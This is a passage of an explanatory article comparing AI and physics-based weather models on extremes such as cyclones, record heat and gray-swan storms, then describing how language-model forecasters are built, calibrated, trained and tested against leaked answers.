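The loss function is the other big difference. Suppose the record temperature in a town is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 36°C. Developers usually train a deterministic model to minimise the average squared error, which it does by forecasting the mean, 36.6°C. A model that forecasts 36.6°C on every such day never predicts a record, even though one in ten of those days sets one.

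Developers trained FGN with a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is equivalent to adding up Brier scores across every possible threshold. For *M* forecasts *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and an outcome *y*,

CRPS = (1/*M*) Σ |*xᵢ* − *y*| − (1/2*M*²) ΣΣ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*|

The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that an ensemble is not penalized merely for including several possibilities. Lower scores are better. In the example, ten forecasts of 36.6°C get an average score of 1.08, and ten forecasts of 36°C get 0.60. An ensemble with nine forecasts of 36°C and one of the record 42°C gets the best average score, 0.54.

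### Cyclone forecasts in daily use

Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in August 2026 that its cyclone model gives about one extra day of lead time, roughly the gain that a decade of progress used to bring. The US National Hurricane Center uses the model alongside physics-based ones, and its forecasters consulted it during Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

AI models have also predicted cyclone tracks well in independent tests. Chalumeau and colleagues, some of whom work for the insurer AXA, compared GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's ensemble on the storms of 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual position. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast on 78%.

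Those percentages leave out some hard cases. The team dropped 12 of its original 53 storms because at least one ensemble had too few forecasts containing the storm. They also chose only cyclones that had reached hurricane strength, so the test does not count false alarms, such as a forecast of a hurricane that never forms. In another benchmark, TCBench, an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested, although TCBench used different models, seasons and scores.

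The AI models are weaker at forecasting a cyclone's intensity. Both GenCast and FGN underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the average error of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10%. The models may have learned this bias from ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds. Their storms resemble ERA5's even though developers later fine-tuned the models on sharper data, but the study could not establish the cause. A coastal town deciding whether to evacuate may therefore get a better forecast of where the storm will land from the AI models, and of how strong the wind will be from ECMWF's ensemble.

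A cyclone's track is also easier for a model to learn than its peak strength. Large-scale winds steer the cyclone, and those winds are common even when the cyclone is exceptional. Peak strength depends on small-scale processes near the centre, and the ones that occur in the worst storms are rare.

### What happens when the strongest storms are missing from training

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training record contains no example as extreme. Researchers cannot wait for enough gray swans to test a model, but they can create them by removing known storms from the model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

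The researchers trained one version of the model on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. The removed data made up a quarter of the total and included nearly all storms of Category 3 and above, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. For a third version, used as a control, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting values, so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad network.

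The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hectopascals in ERA5, which the team treated as Category 5. The full version and the control forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms could follow a cyclone for about the first day. Once the real storm approached 988 hectopascals, the forecast storm almost stopped strengthening, and it barely got below 980. When the forecast began with a cyclone already beyond that limit, the model predicted it would weaken.

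In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Every forecast from the model version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3, and nothing in the output indicated that the storm was beyond what the model could predict. Its scores didn't reveal the problem either, since it did as well as the other versions on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms.

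The reduced training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures well below 988 hectopascals, so the failure was not simply an inability to produce low pressures. Those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. The two kinds of storm have different combinations of wind, pressure and temperature, and what the model learned from storms outside the tropics did not carry over to tropical cyclones.

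Training on strong storms in one ocean partly carried over to another. The team trained some further versions without strong Western Pacific cyclones and others without strong North Atlantic ones, then had each forecast the Category 5 storms of the ocean it had missed. These versions predicted that every storm would strengthen, and for many they forecast pressures well below 970 hectopascals. In the Western Pacific, their results matched those of the full version for three of the 13 storms. For a global model, a storm that would be unprecedented in one ocean may therefore be only an out-of-place event, because similar storms have happened in another.

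A 2024 storm in Dubai brought about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for the region. Messori and colleagues describe a later study in which Sun and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model AIFS both forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. Sun's group attributes this to similar rainstorms in other regions in the training data and calls the effect "translocation". One well-forecast storm is weak evidence, since people choose such cases after the event, but the explanation fits the experiment with the two oceans.

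Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same limit, because they learn in much the same way. That is plausible, but their experiment tested only one model, and only on cyclones. Heat may be easier to extrapolate than cyclones, because a hotter heatwave can have much the same structure as a milder one.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead left the models as they were and looked for real weather that exceeded the records in the training data. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020 alone, according to Messori and colleagues' summary. These are counts of grid points, and a single heatwave can break the record at thousands of them, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

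Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution model, HRES. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all forecasts, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew as the weather went further past the old record. A model whose forecasts stayed near the old record would show the same pattern, since each further degree of heat would add a degree to its error.

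The growth in error does not by itself prove that explanation, because any imperfect forecaster tends to have larger errors on more extreme outcomes. Evaluating forecasts only on days when a record fell also makes exaggerated forecasts look good, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The comparison with HRES is better evidence because both kinds of model were tested on the same days.

How AI models compare with physics-based models varies from event to event. In the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES locally but worse over the whole area and period. They predicted the sharp drop in temperature afterwards better than HRES did. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the physics-based models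 did, but they predicted far too gradual a temperature change. For the record rain in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but predicted too little of it.

### The case for judging AI models by their probabilities

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison with HRES is unfair. The AI models in Zhang's study are deterministic and are trained to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES gives one physically possible outcome. In the example of the town, an AI model would forecast 36.6°C every time, while a good physics-based model would forecast 42°C about one time in ten. The physics-based model would predict the right number of records even if it put them on the wrong days.

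This explains why deterministic AI models predict too few records, but it cannot fully explain their larger errors on the records that occurred. On a day that reaches 42°C, the forecast of 36.6°C is 5.4°C too low. A single run that produces one of the two outcomes at random is 6°C too low nine times in ten and exactly right the tenth time, so its average error is also 5.4°C. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on those days. It could have had better information about them, tended to forecast higher temperatures, or been compared against a reference dataset that suited it. The AI models may also have failed to extrapolate.

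The same objection is weak when applied to the cyclone experiment, because all the versions of FourCastNet had the same loss function and only those trained without strong storms failed so badly.

Wessel and colleagues then compared ensembles with ensembles, which they consider the fair comparison. They tested GenCast and FGN against ECMWF's ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble that they had statistically corrected for its past errors, as weather services commonly do.

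| Forecasts of record heat | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, three days ahead | n/a | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records that happened per record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The middle row shows calibration, where 1 is ideal. ECMWF's raw ensemble predicted too few records, and the corrected version predicted too many. That partly explains why the corrected version missed so few, and why the AI models still have better Brier scores, which also penalise false alarms. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

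These results depend on which dataset is treated as the true temperature. The main test used the estimates from which HRES starts its forecasts. Those contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022, compared with 622,799 in ERA5, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and for forecasts valid at midnight GMT, ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score on records.

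Thermometer readings provide a more independent test. At 5,778 weather stations, FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. The advantage is probably real, though smaller than it appears in the table. But about half the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because each forecast value covers a grid cell up to about 28 kilometres across, while a thermometer measures a single spot.

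### Why the studies disagree

The definition of a record explains much of the apparent conflict between these findings. Under Wessel and colleagues' definition, an unusually mild January night can set a record even though the training data contain far higher temperatures at the same place in July. Many such records test whether a model can recognise unusual weather for the season, which a model can do well without being able to extrapolate beyond its training data. Sun and colleagues set a much harder test by removing a whole class of storm from the training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation.

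How well a model performs also depends on the type of weather. Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, so even a coarse model can represent a heatwave. Coarse models have more trouble with cyclones, whose strongest winds occupy a small ring around the centre, and with heavy rain, which can fall on one valley and miss the next. Almeida and colleagues also found that AI ensembles captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

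Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models, which should help to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of missing examples. For now, a probabilistic AI model seems better for estimating the chance of record heat a few days ahead, though the evidence covers one year and uses the 2022 version of ECMWF's ensemble. Ignoring the physics-based models would be unwise when forecasting a cyclone's peak strength or the rainfall in an exceptional storm.

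Which model is better also depends on the decision. Messori and colleagues include a comparison of AIFS with HRES on extreme temperature and wind that used the same cost-loss rule that applies to hospital alarms. HRES caught more of the extremes, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was worth more where protection was cheap compared with the loss, and AIFS where it was expensive.

### Combining AI with physics

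Weather services can use physics-based and learned models together. Forecasters can weigh the models by judgment, and software can also combine them into hybrids. Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in such hybrids. In the most common kind, a physics-based model makes the forecast and a learned model corrects its usual errors. A hybrid like this came first for all variables and lead times in ECMWF's 2025 competition for forecasts several weeks ahead.

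In another kind, the AI model predicts the large-scale weather and a physics-based model fills in the detail, so each does the part it is good at. Canadian researchers kept the large-scale winds in their physics-based model close to GraphCast's forecast, which improved its accuracy without losing fine detail. For the floods in North China in July 2023, a team ran a detailed regional model with Pangu-Weather supplying the conditions at its edges. This gave useful forecasts of where more than 400 millimetres of rain would fall 8.5 days in advance, compared with three days when an American physics-based model supplied those conditions.

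Hybrids still need a learned component that gives reasonable results in unfamiliar weather. Adding simulated extremes to the training data might help, and KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang worked on the study, lists this among the team's proposals. Giving rare storms more weight in training would not be enough for gray swans, because the training data contains no examples of them. A learned model that cannot go beyond its own training data would be a poor choice for generating those examples.

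In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using AI to steer a physics-based model. They start 400 simulations of a summer in PlaSim, a simplified climate model. At intervals, an AI model forecasts how each simulation will develop. The program copies those that seem likely to produce a severe heatwave and stops those that seem less likely to. It keeps track of the copying so that it can calculate how likely each heatwave would have been without this selection.

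With this method, 400 simulations gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary simulations gave reliable frequencies only for heatwaves up to about one in 50 years. When the team used the AI model alone to generate heatwaves, it got the frequencies wrong even for events that happen once a decade. Its forecasts were good enough to rank the simulations, while the physics-based model generated the extreme heatwaves. These frequencies are for PlaSim's simplified climate, and the team did not test how closely they match those in the real climate.

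In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took Hurricane Fiona, which went north to Canada in 2022, and looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have sent it into the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physics with learned corrections. With it, they could calculate which changes to the starting state would bring the outcome closer to the target, and they repeated that calculation 1,000 times.

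The resulting storm turned west like Sandy but had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940. The method shows that one this strong is possible in the model but doesn't estimate its probability. Such a storm is probably very unlikely, since none of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything close. The pressure is only a rough guide because the grid was far too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

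Neither study trained a forecasting model on the storms and heatwaves it produced. Sun and colleagues warn that a model may learn something false if a synthetic cyclone doesn't fit into realistic global weather. Messori and colleagues describe training on simulations of warmer climates as largely untested. Nobody can say how much this remedy helps until someone repeats the experiment with the missing cyclones and puts simulated ones in their place.

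### Where observations are thin

Poorer regions often have few weather stations and balloon launches, which can make AI forecasts there less accurate and their errors harder to detect. The training data for these regions contain fewer measurements and more estimates from a physics-based model, and the starting state of each forecast is less certain. Testing a forecast against ERA5 or a similar dataset can hide both problems, because the forecast and the dataset may share the same errors.

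Wessel and colleagues' results for Africa are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Africa was among the regions where the AI models had the smallest advantage in forecasting record heat. Statistically correcting ECMWF's ensemble improved its forecasts of records by 14% worldwide but by only 2–3% in Africa. FGN improved temperature forecasts almost everywhere, but part of western Central Africa was one of the few exceptions. However, Central Africa also had some of the largest gains in forecasting very hot weather just short of a record, perhaps because ECMWF's ensemble did so badly there. ERA5 and the HRES estimates also differ on where in Africa the extremes happened, so the reference data may explain part of the pattern.

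In South Asia the choice of model makes a large difference. *MAUSAM* (2025), which checked AI models against ground observations during the monsoon, found that AIFS had the smallest overall errors and that GraphCast underestimated extreme rainfall far more than the others. Over Bangladesh, a study in Messori's review found that GraphCast had the lowest average error for rain one to three days ahead. But for extreme rain it had a worse threat score and more false alarms than two physics-based models, so a weather service that chose a model by its average error would have picked the wrong one for floods.

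None of these studies separates the effect of sparse observations from that of the local weather. Tropical rain comes largely from small, short-lived storms, which are hard to forecast even with good data. Researchers could test the two effects separately by removing stations from a well-observed region and retraining a model, much as Sun and colleagues removed storms. A national weather service can check the candidates against its own rain gauges, but a few seasons of readings will include very few extreme days.

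## How language models are built into forecasters

Weather models learn from decades of regular measurements. Nobody has such a record for most questions about wars, elections, lawsuits or new medicines, where the evidence is mainly in news reports, speeches and official documents. A language-model forecaster searches this text and turns what it finds into a probability. It usually uses a general-purpose model such as GPT or Gemini. Developers add a program called a scaffold, which controls when the model searches, how many forecasts it makes and how the forecasts are combined into a single answer.

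Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one such forecast. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The blog's author asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of these infections was to halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

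### From a question to a first estimate

The system must first establish what the question means. Halving the rate of colds, for example, could mean half as many colds or half as many people catching one in a given year. A superforecaster, a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, answered the same question with a probability of 5–10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. Developers reduce such ambiguity by giving the system more than the question. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave their forecaster the date of the forecast, the deadline and the rules for deciding the answer, and told it to follow the rules if they conflicted with the question.

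The system then splits the question into parts. FutureSearch's system started three subagents, separate runs of a model that each researched one part. After two minutes, it had read 16 websites and was checking whether a type of air cleaning could spread to most homes by 2040. According to its final answer, treatments would have to work against more than 200 viruses, get through trials and approval in time, and then be adopted by people who might not bother with a daily nasal spray to avoid a mild illness.

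The chances of such steps multiply, so if each of three steps has a 40% chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of all three is 6.4%. Raising each step to 50% would nearly double the answer to 12.5%, so small errors in the estimates compound. The system's output also included the caveat that the United States does not routinely count colds, so a real fall might be hard to prove. That lowers the chance that the question resolves as "yes", but it is irrelevant to a donor who only wants fewer colds.

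A forecaster also needs a base rate. FutureSearch's system pointed to 50 years of failed vaccine research, which supports a low starting estimate but is not a rate. A better starting point would be how often common infections have halved within 14 years.

For questions about whether something will happen by a deadline, the forecasting company Mantic has its model describe several scenarios. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* explains that the model gives each scenario a weight and a spread of possible dates. The probability of the event by time *T* is then

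*P*(*T*) = Σ *wᵢFᵢ*(*T*)

where *wᵢ* is the weight of scenario *i* and *Fᵢ*(*T*) is the chance that the event happens by *T* in that scenario. One of Mantic's examples is "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", for which its search agents would look for a military build-up in the Caribbean and statements by President Trump. With invented numbers, a 20% weight on an escalation that has a 60% chance of ending in an attack by the deadline, and an 80% weight on a standoff with a 5% chance, gives 16%.

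Language models are less useful when the evidence is a series of numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites a test in which removing the language model from several forecasters left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. To forecast next month's inflation, a scaffold could have the model run a statistical program and use news only to adjust the result.

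### Searching in rounds

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Without search, the system had a Brier score of 0.1230. The score improved to 0.1174 when the model wrote three searches in advance and ran them on the better of two search services. It improved again to 0.1140 when the model could read each set of results before choosing its next search.

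Search made a much larger difference in a small live test than in those backtests. The team ran the system on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. On 64 markets that closed by 26 August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, worse than always answering 50%, because the model often gave high probabilities to wrong outcomes. This was probably because its training data ended more than a year earlier.

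Some earlier studies found that search made no difference. Alur and colleagues think this was partly because those studies gave the model the market price, which already reflects much of the news. In their own test on market questions without search, adding the price improved the model's score from 0.116 to 0.103, which was still worse than the 0.096 scored by the price alone. With both search and the price, the system scored 0.075.

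### Combining several forecasts

The same system can give quite different answers to the same question. One run may miss an important article, and another may rely on the wrong base rate. Averaging the runs helps for a mathematical reason. If *pᵢ* are the forecasts, *p̄* is their average and *o* is the outcome, then

average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² = (*p̄* − *o*)² + average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

The left side is the expected Brier score of a run picked at random. The average forecast scores lower by exactly the last term, which measures how much the runs differ. Suppose two runs on the colds question gave 2% and 20%. If colds did not halve, the runs would score 0.0202 on average, while their average forecast of 11% would score 0.0121. That is an improvement of 0.0081, and it would be the same if colds did halve.

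Alur and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first five runs, and they settled on ten. They also tried having a language model combine the runs.

| How the system reached its answer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A single run | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of ten | 0.1140 |
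| A model searches for facts that settle the runs' disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Plain average, then recalibration | 0.1076 |

A model that only read the ten forecasts did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The version in the fifth row looked up disputed facts, such as a base rate, and replaced the average only when its confidence in the change was high. Its advantage over the average is only 0.0015, smaller than the gap between the two figures the team gives for a single run, so the advantage may not be meaningful.

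Averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share, so Mantic looked for models that were accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that combining them helped little. The best mix of five forecasts had two from a model Mantic trained and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 from this mix reduced its accuracy more than removing any other model.

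### Recalibrating and capping the answer

Language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues describe forecasts of about 60% for events that deserved 85%, and suspect that the habit comes from training on human ratings. Developers can correct for it with Platt scaling, which works on the log-odds of a forecast, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, the new log-odds are 2.08, or odds of 8 to 1 and a probability of about 89%. A forecast of 20% becomes 11%. A value of *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 moves them towards it. Changing *b* raises or lowers every forecast. Developers usually fit both numbers to past forecasts, but Alur and colleagues took *a* = √3 from earlier research to avoid tailoring it to their test questions.

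This step cut the Brier score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than averaging had given. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI forecasters, found an average improvement of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from early 2025. But when Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a forecaster based on the newer GPT-5.1, the forecaster's score got 1.7% worse. A correction for one model's hedging may be too strong for another, so developers should refit it whenever they change models.

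The correction can also make forecasts of rare events too low. With *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 10% becomes 3.6%. If 10% was right, an official who acts on any risk above 5% would wrongly decide not to act.

Many developers also cap their forecasts, for example at 2% and 98%. Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2% lowers the score by 0.019 on a natural-log scale if the event does not happen and raises it by 3.0 if it does. The cap therefore improves the average score if events forecast at 0.1% happen more than about once in 160 times. In a tournament, it limits the damage from software bugs and misread articles at little loss of score. In an advisor on disasters, the same cap would hide the difference between a 1-in-50 danger and a 1-in-1,000 danger.

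### Updating when news arrives

*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, describes a forecast at time *t* as

*pₜ* = *f*(*q*, *Eₜ*, *Mₜ*₋₁)

where *q* is the question, *Eₜ* is the evidence that the latest search finds, *M* is whatever the system has kept from earlier and *f* is the model. In principle, news should multiply the odds by how much more likely that news would be if the event were coming than if it were not. If a successful drug trial were three times as likely in a future where colds halve by 2040, the 7% forecast would rise to about 18%. Telling a model to reason this way may not help, though. In two small Metaculus experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their title, the name for this kind of updating, did worse than others.

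Models can also struggle to combine old news with new. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared small models' updates with those of human forecasters. The models did not consistently improve when given every news item on a question in order instead of only the latest, and they often became worse at matching the direction of the humans' updates. Today's larger models may cope better. Another approach is to keep a short written summary and a current probability, and revise both after each search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that such a system had the best overall score among the agents compared, but only in backtests.

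A forecast can need updating even when nothing happens. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening within ten weeks, and the risk is the same each week. After five quiet weeks, the chance of an attack in the remaining five is about 5%, but a system that updates only on news will still show 10%.

### What separates good forecasters from weaker ones

Metaculus's synthesis covers 11 of its own analyses from October 2024 to May 2026. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple systems with the newest models finished in the top five. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a leading model, and differences between scaffolds began to show.

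The five best systems that autumn beat a simple system by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, which compares forecasters on the same questions. New models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so the lead equals roughly six to twelve months of model progress, and Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine. That estimate may be too high, because Metaculus picked the five systems after the results were in and some of their lead was probably luck. But it also leaves out the value of searching the news and combining five forecasts, because Metaculus's simple systems already do both.

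The rankings also suggest that scaffolds have improved. Metaculus ran many models with the same simple prompt. The best of these systems came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026.

The autumn winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the other entrants. The top 15 spent about $1.40 per question, and the bottom half of the winners spent about $0.50. Entrants that used more research sources also tended to score higher, although no search service was consistently better.

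Much of this did not recur in the next survey. Metaculus compared 33 features of the spring 2026 systems with their scores and found no statistically significant link after correcting for the number of tests. Among the autumn winners, the correlation with score was 0.48 for capping and 0.38 for calculating base rates. In spring, these fell to −0.03 and 0.02. Systems that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower, but that could be chance.

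Surveys like these cannot easily separate the effect of a technique from the skill of the people who use it, or show the value of a step such as averaging when most good systems already include it. The Bridgewater tests are better evidence because they changed one part at a time, although most were backtests of a single system.

### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can also train the model itself to forecast. They collect questions whose answers became known after the model's original training data ended, have it make several forecasts for each, and adjust it to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. Mantic did this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, using about 10,000 questions and the Brier score as the reward. Mantic found the logarithmic score less stable in training, perhaps because it can penalize a single confident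 mistake almost without limit.

Mantic tested the trained model on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, using a score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. Always forecasting the previous tournament's base rate would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, training added only 3 points. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so the model may have picked up facts about the test period that a live forecaster could not have known.

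Smaller models improve too. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, improving its Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error. The trained model beat one from the same family with seven times as many parameters. But according to Metaculus, no model trained this way has clearly outperformed the best general models.

Good questions are scarce, so *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates them from daily news. Each answer must be short, appear word for word in the article, and have only one correct form. In an early version, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on such questions matched the much larger gpt-oss-120b. A later version, *Curating the Future*, reports that training on the raw questions made forecasts worse and that careful selection was necessary. Questions drawn from news articles concern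 events that happened and that a journalist thought worth reporting, so they may teach a model little about crises that did not occur.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions instead. It stores each forecast and updates the model only after the outcome is known, which prevents the answer from leaking into the training. Three models improved over successive rounds, but the method can't provide feedback until the events have happened.

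### Keeping related forecasts consistent

A system that answers each question separately can contradict itself. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a candidate with a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. At least one forecast must be wrong, because a win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction but makes the first forecast less accurate if 40% was right.

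In their solution, a language model writes related questions for each original one, such as the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives, or stricter and looser versions. The forecaster answers them all, and a second model, trained for this purpose, uses the answers and the reasoning behind them to revise every probability. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%. Averaging ten ordinary runs improved the score by 6.6%, so this simpler method provides much of the benefit.

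The correction shrank the contradictions by 82–90%, depending on the type. Probabilities for a full set of alternatives should add up to 100%, but they typically missed that total by about 47 percentage points before the correction and about 15 afterwards. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. An untrained model given the same task removed every contradiction and made the Brier score 4% worse.

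Training for accuracy can also reduce contradictions, though not all of them. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model trained on news questions, reports that the model improved on most consistency checks but got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Mantic's scenario method prevents one contradiction by design, because within a single run an event can never be given a lower probability of happening by a later deadline than by an earlier one.

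### What goes wrong in live use

Live systems also make mistakes that have little to do with judgment. Metaculus gives the example of nostreambot, which finished ninth in autumn 2025. It lost 80 points on one question because of an error with units, and about 150 more by failing to answer ten questions. Metaculus recommends making a system reliable before making it more elaborate.

Some systems misread a question that is still open as already settled and forecast close to 0% or 100%. A wrong forecast of 99% adds about as much to a total Brier score as 98 correct forecasts of 90%. Metaculus advises developers to add an explicit check for this error. Developers could, for example, tell the model that the question is still open and require a dated source before the model accepts that an event has happened.

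Stale articles cause similar errors, and search services are poor at dating what they find. When Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information from before 21 July 2024, it returned a July 2025 share price from a live display on an older page. Such an error in a backtest gives the model information from after the forecast date. The greater danger in live use is an old report that looks current, such as news of a ceasefire that has since collapsed.

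Agents also cannot open some web pages that people can. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that they have particular trouble with JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their content. If an agent cannot open the page with the only official figure, it may rely on second-hand reports without the user knowing. Preseen's agent has, however, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from PDF files, which most people could not do. The newsletter also reports occasional mistakes with probability and overconfident reasoning.

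An agent can do research in half an hour that would take the newsletter's author a week. That is fast enough for many political and business decisions, but the August flood in Nepal reached the border within minutes. Even FutureSearch's five-minute forecast would have left almost no time to warn people there.

Frequent updates also cost money. At $8 per forecast, hourly forecasts on 100 questions would cost $19,200 a day, compared with $3,360 at the $1.40 that the best Metaculus entrants spent. It would be cheaper to have a small model scan the news constantly and to start the full research only when something relevant changes. However, if the small model misses the first report of a crisis, the full research does not start.

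## How accurate language-model forecasters are on live questions

Developers like to test forecasters on past events because thousands of answers are available at once, but a language model's training data may already include those answers. For example, a model asked today who will win the 2022 World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty, because it was trained on reports of the final. Live questions avoid this problem because nobody can answer them yet when the system gives its forecast.

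### How backtests leak the answer

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the outcome gets into a backtest. The first is through training data. Each new model learns from more recent text, so a question that tested last year's model fairly may only test whether this year's model remembers the answer. The second is through search, because old web pages change and date filters don't catch every update. Bridgewater's team, for example, received a share price from a year too late.

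To close the search leak, Ye and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. The models could read only material written up to a day before each question closed. The researchers tested nine models on 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all of them newer than the models. Searching the archive still improved the Brier scores of eight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179, but it made forecasts worse where the archive held only speculation. A live user would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers kept only questions for which the archive held strong evidence for the outcome that later happened, and open questions can't be selected that way.

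It is hard to rule out that models saw the answers in training, even when researchers try. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models, without search, on Polymarket questions that closed on or after 30 June 2025. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. The paper treats these questions as new to all four models, but it lists training cutoffs of July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for three of them, which may therefore have seen some of the answers. Average scores were no better on questions that closed before 2025. Leaked answers seem to have helped mainly with famous events, since heavily traded questions were harder than obscure ones among the questions treated as new, but not among those whose answers the models could have read in training.

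Metaculus (2026) uses live questions in FutureEval, its benchmark for AI forecasters, because developers cannot train on answers that do not exist yet. But researchers have to wait for the events, so they get far fewer answers than they would with questions about the past, and most of those answers are about the next few months. By the time researchers can score a system, it is already some months old.

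### Metaculus's Pros against a team of bots

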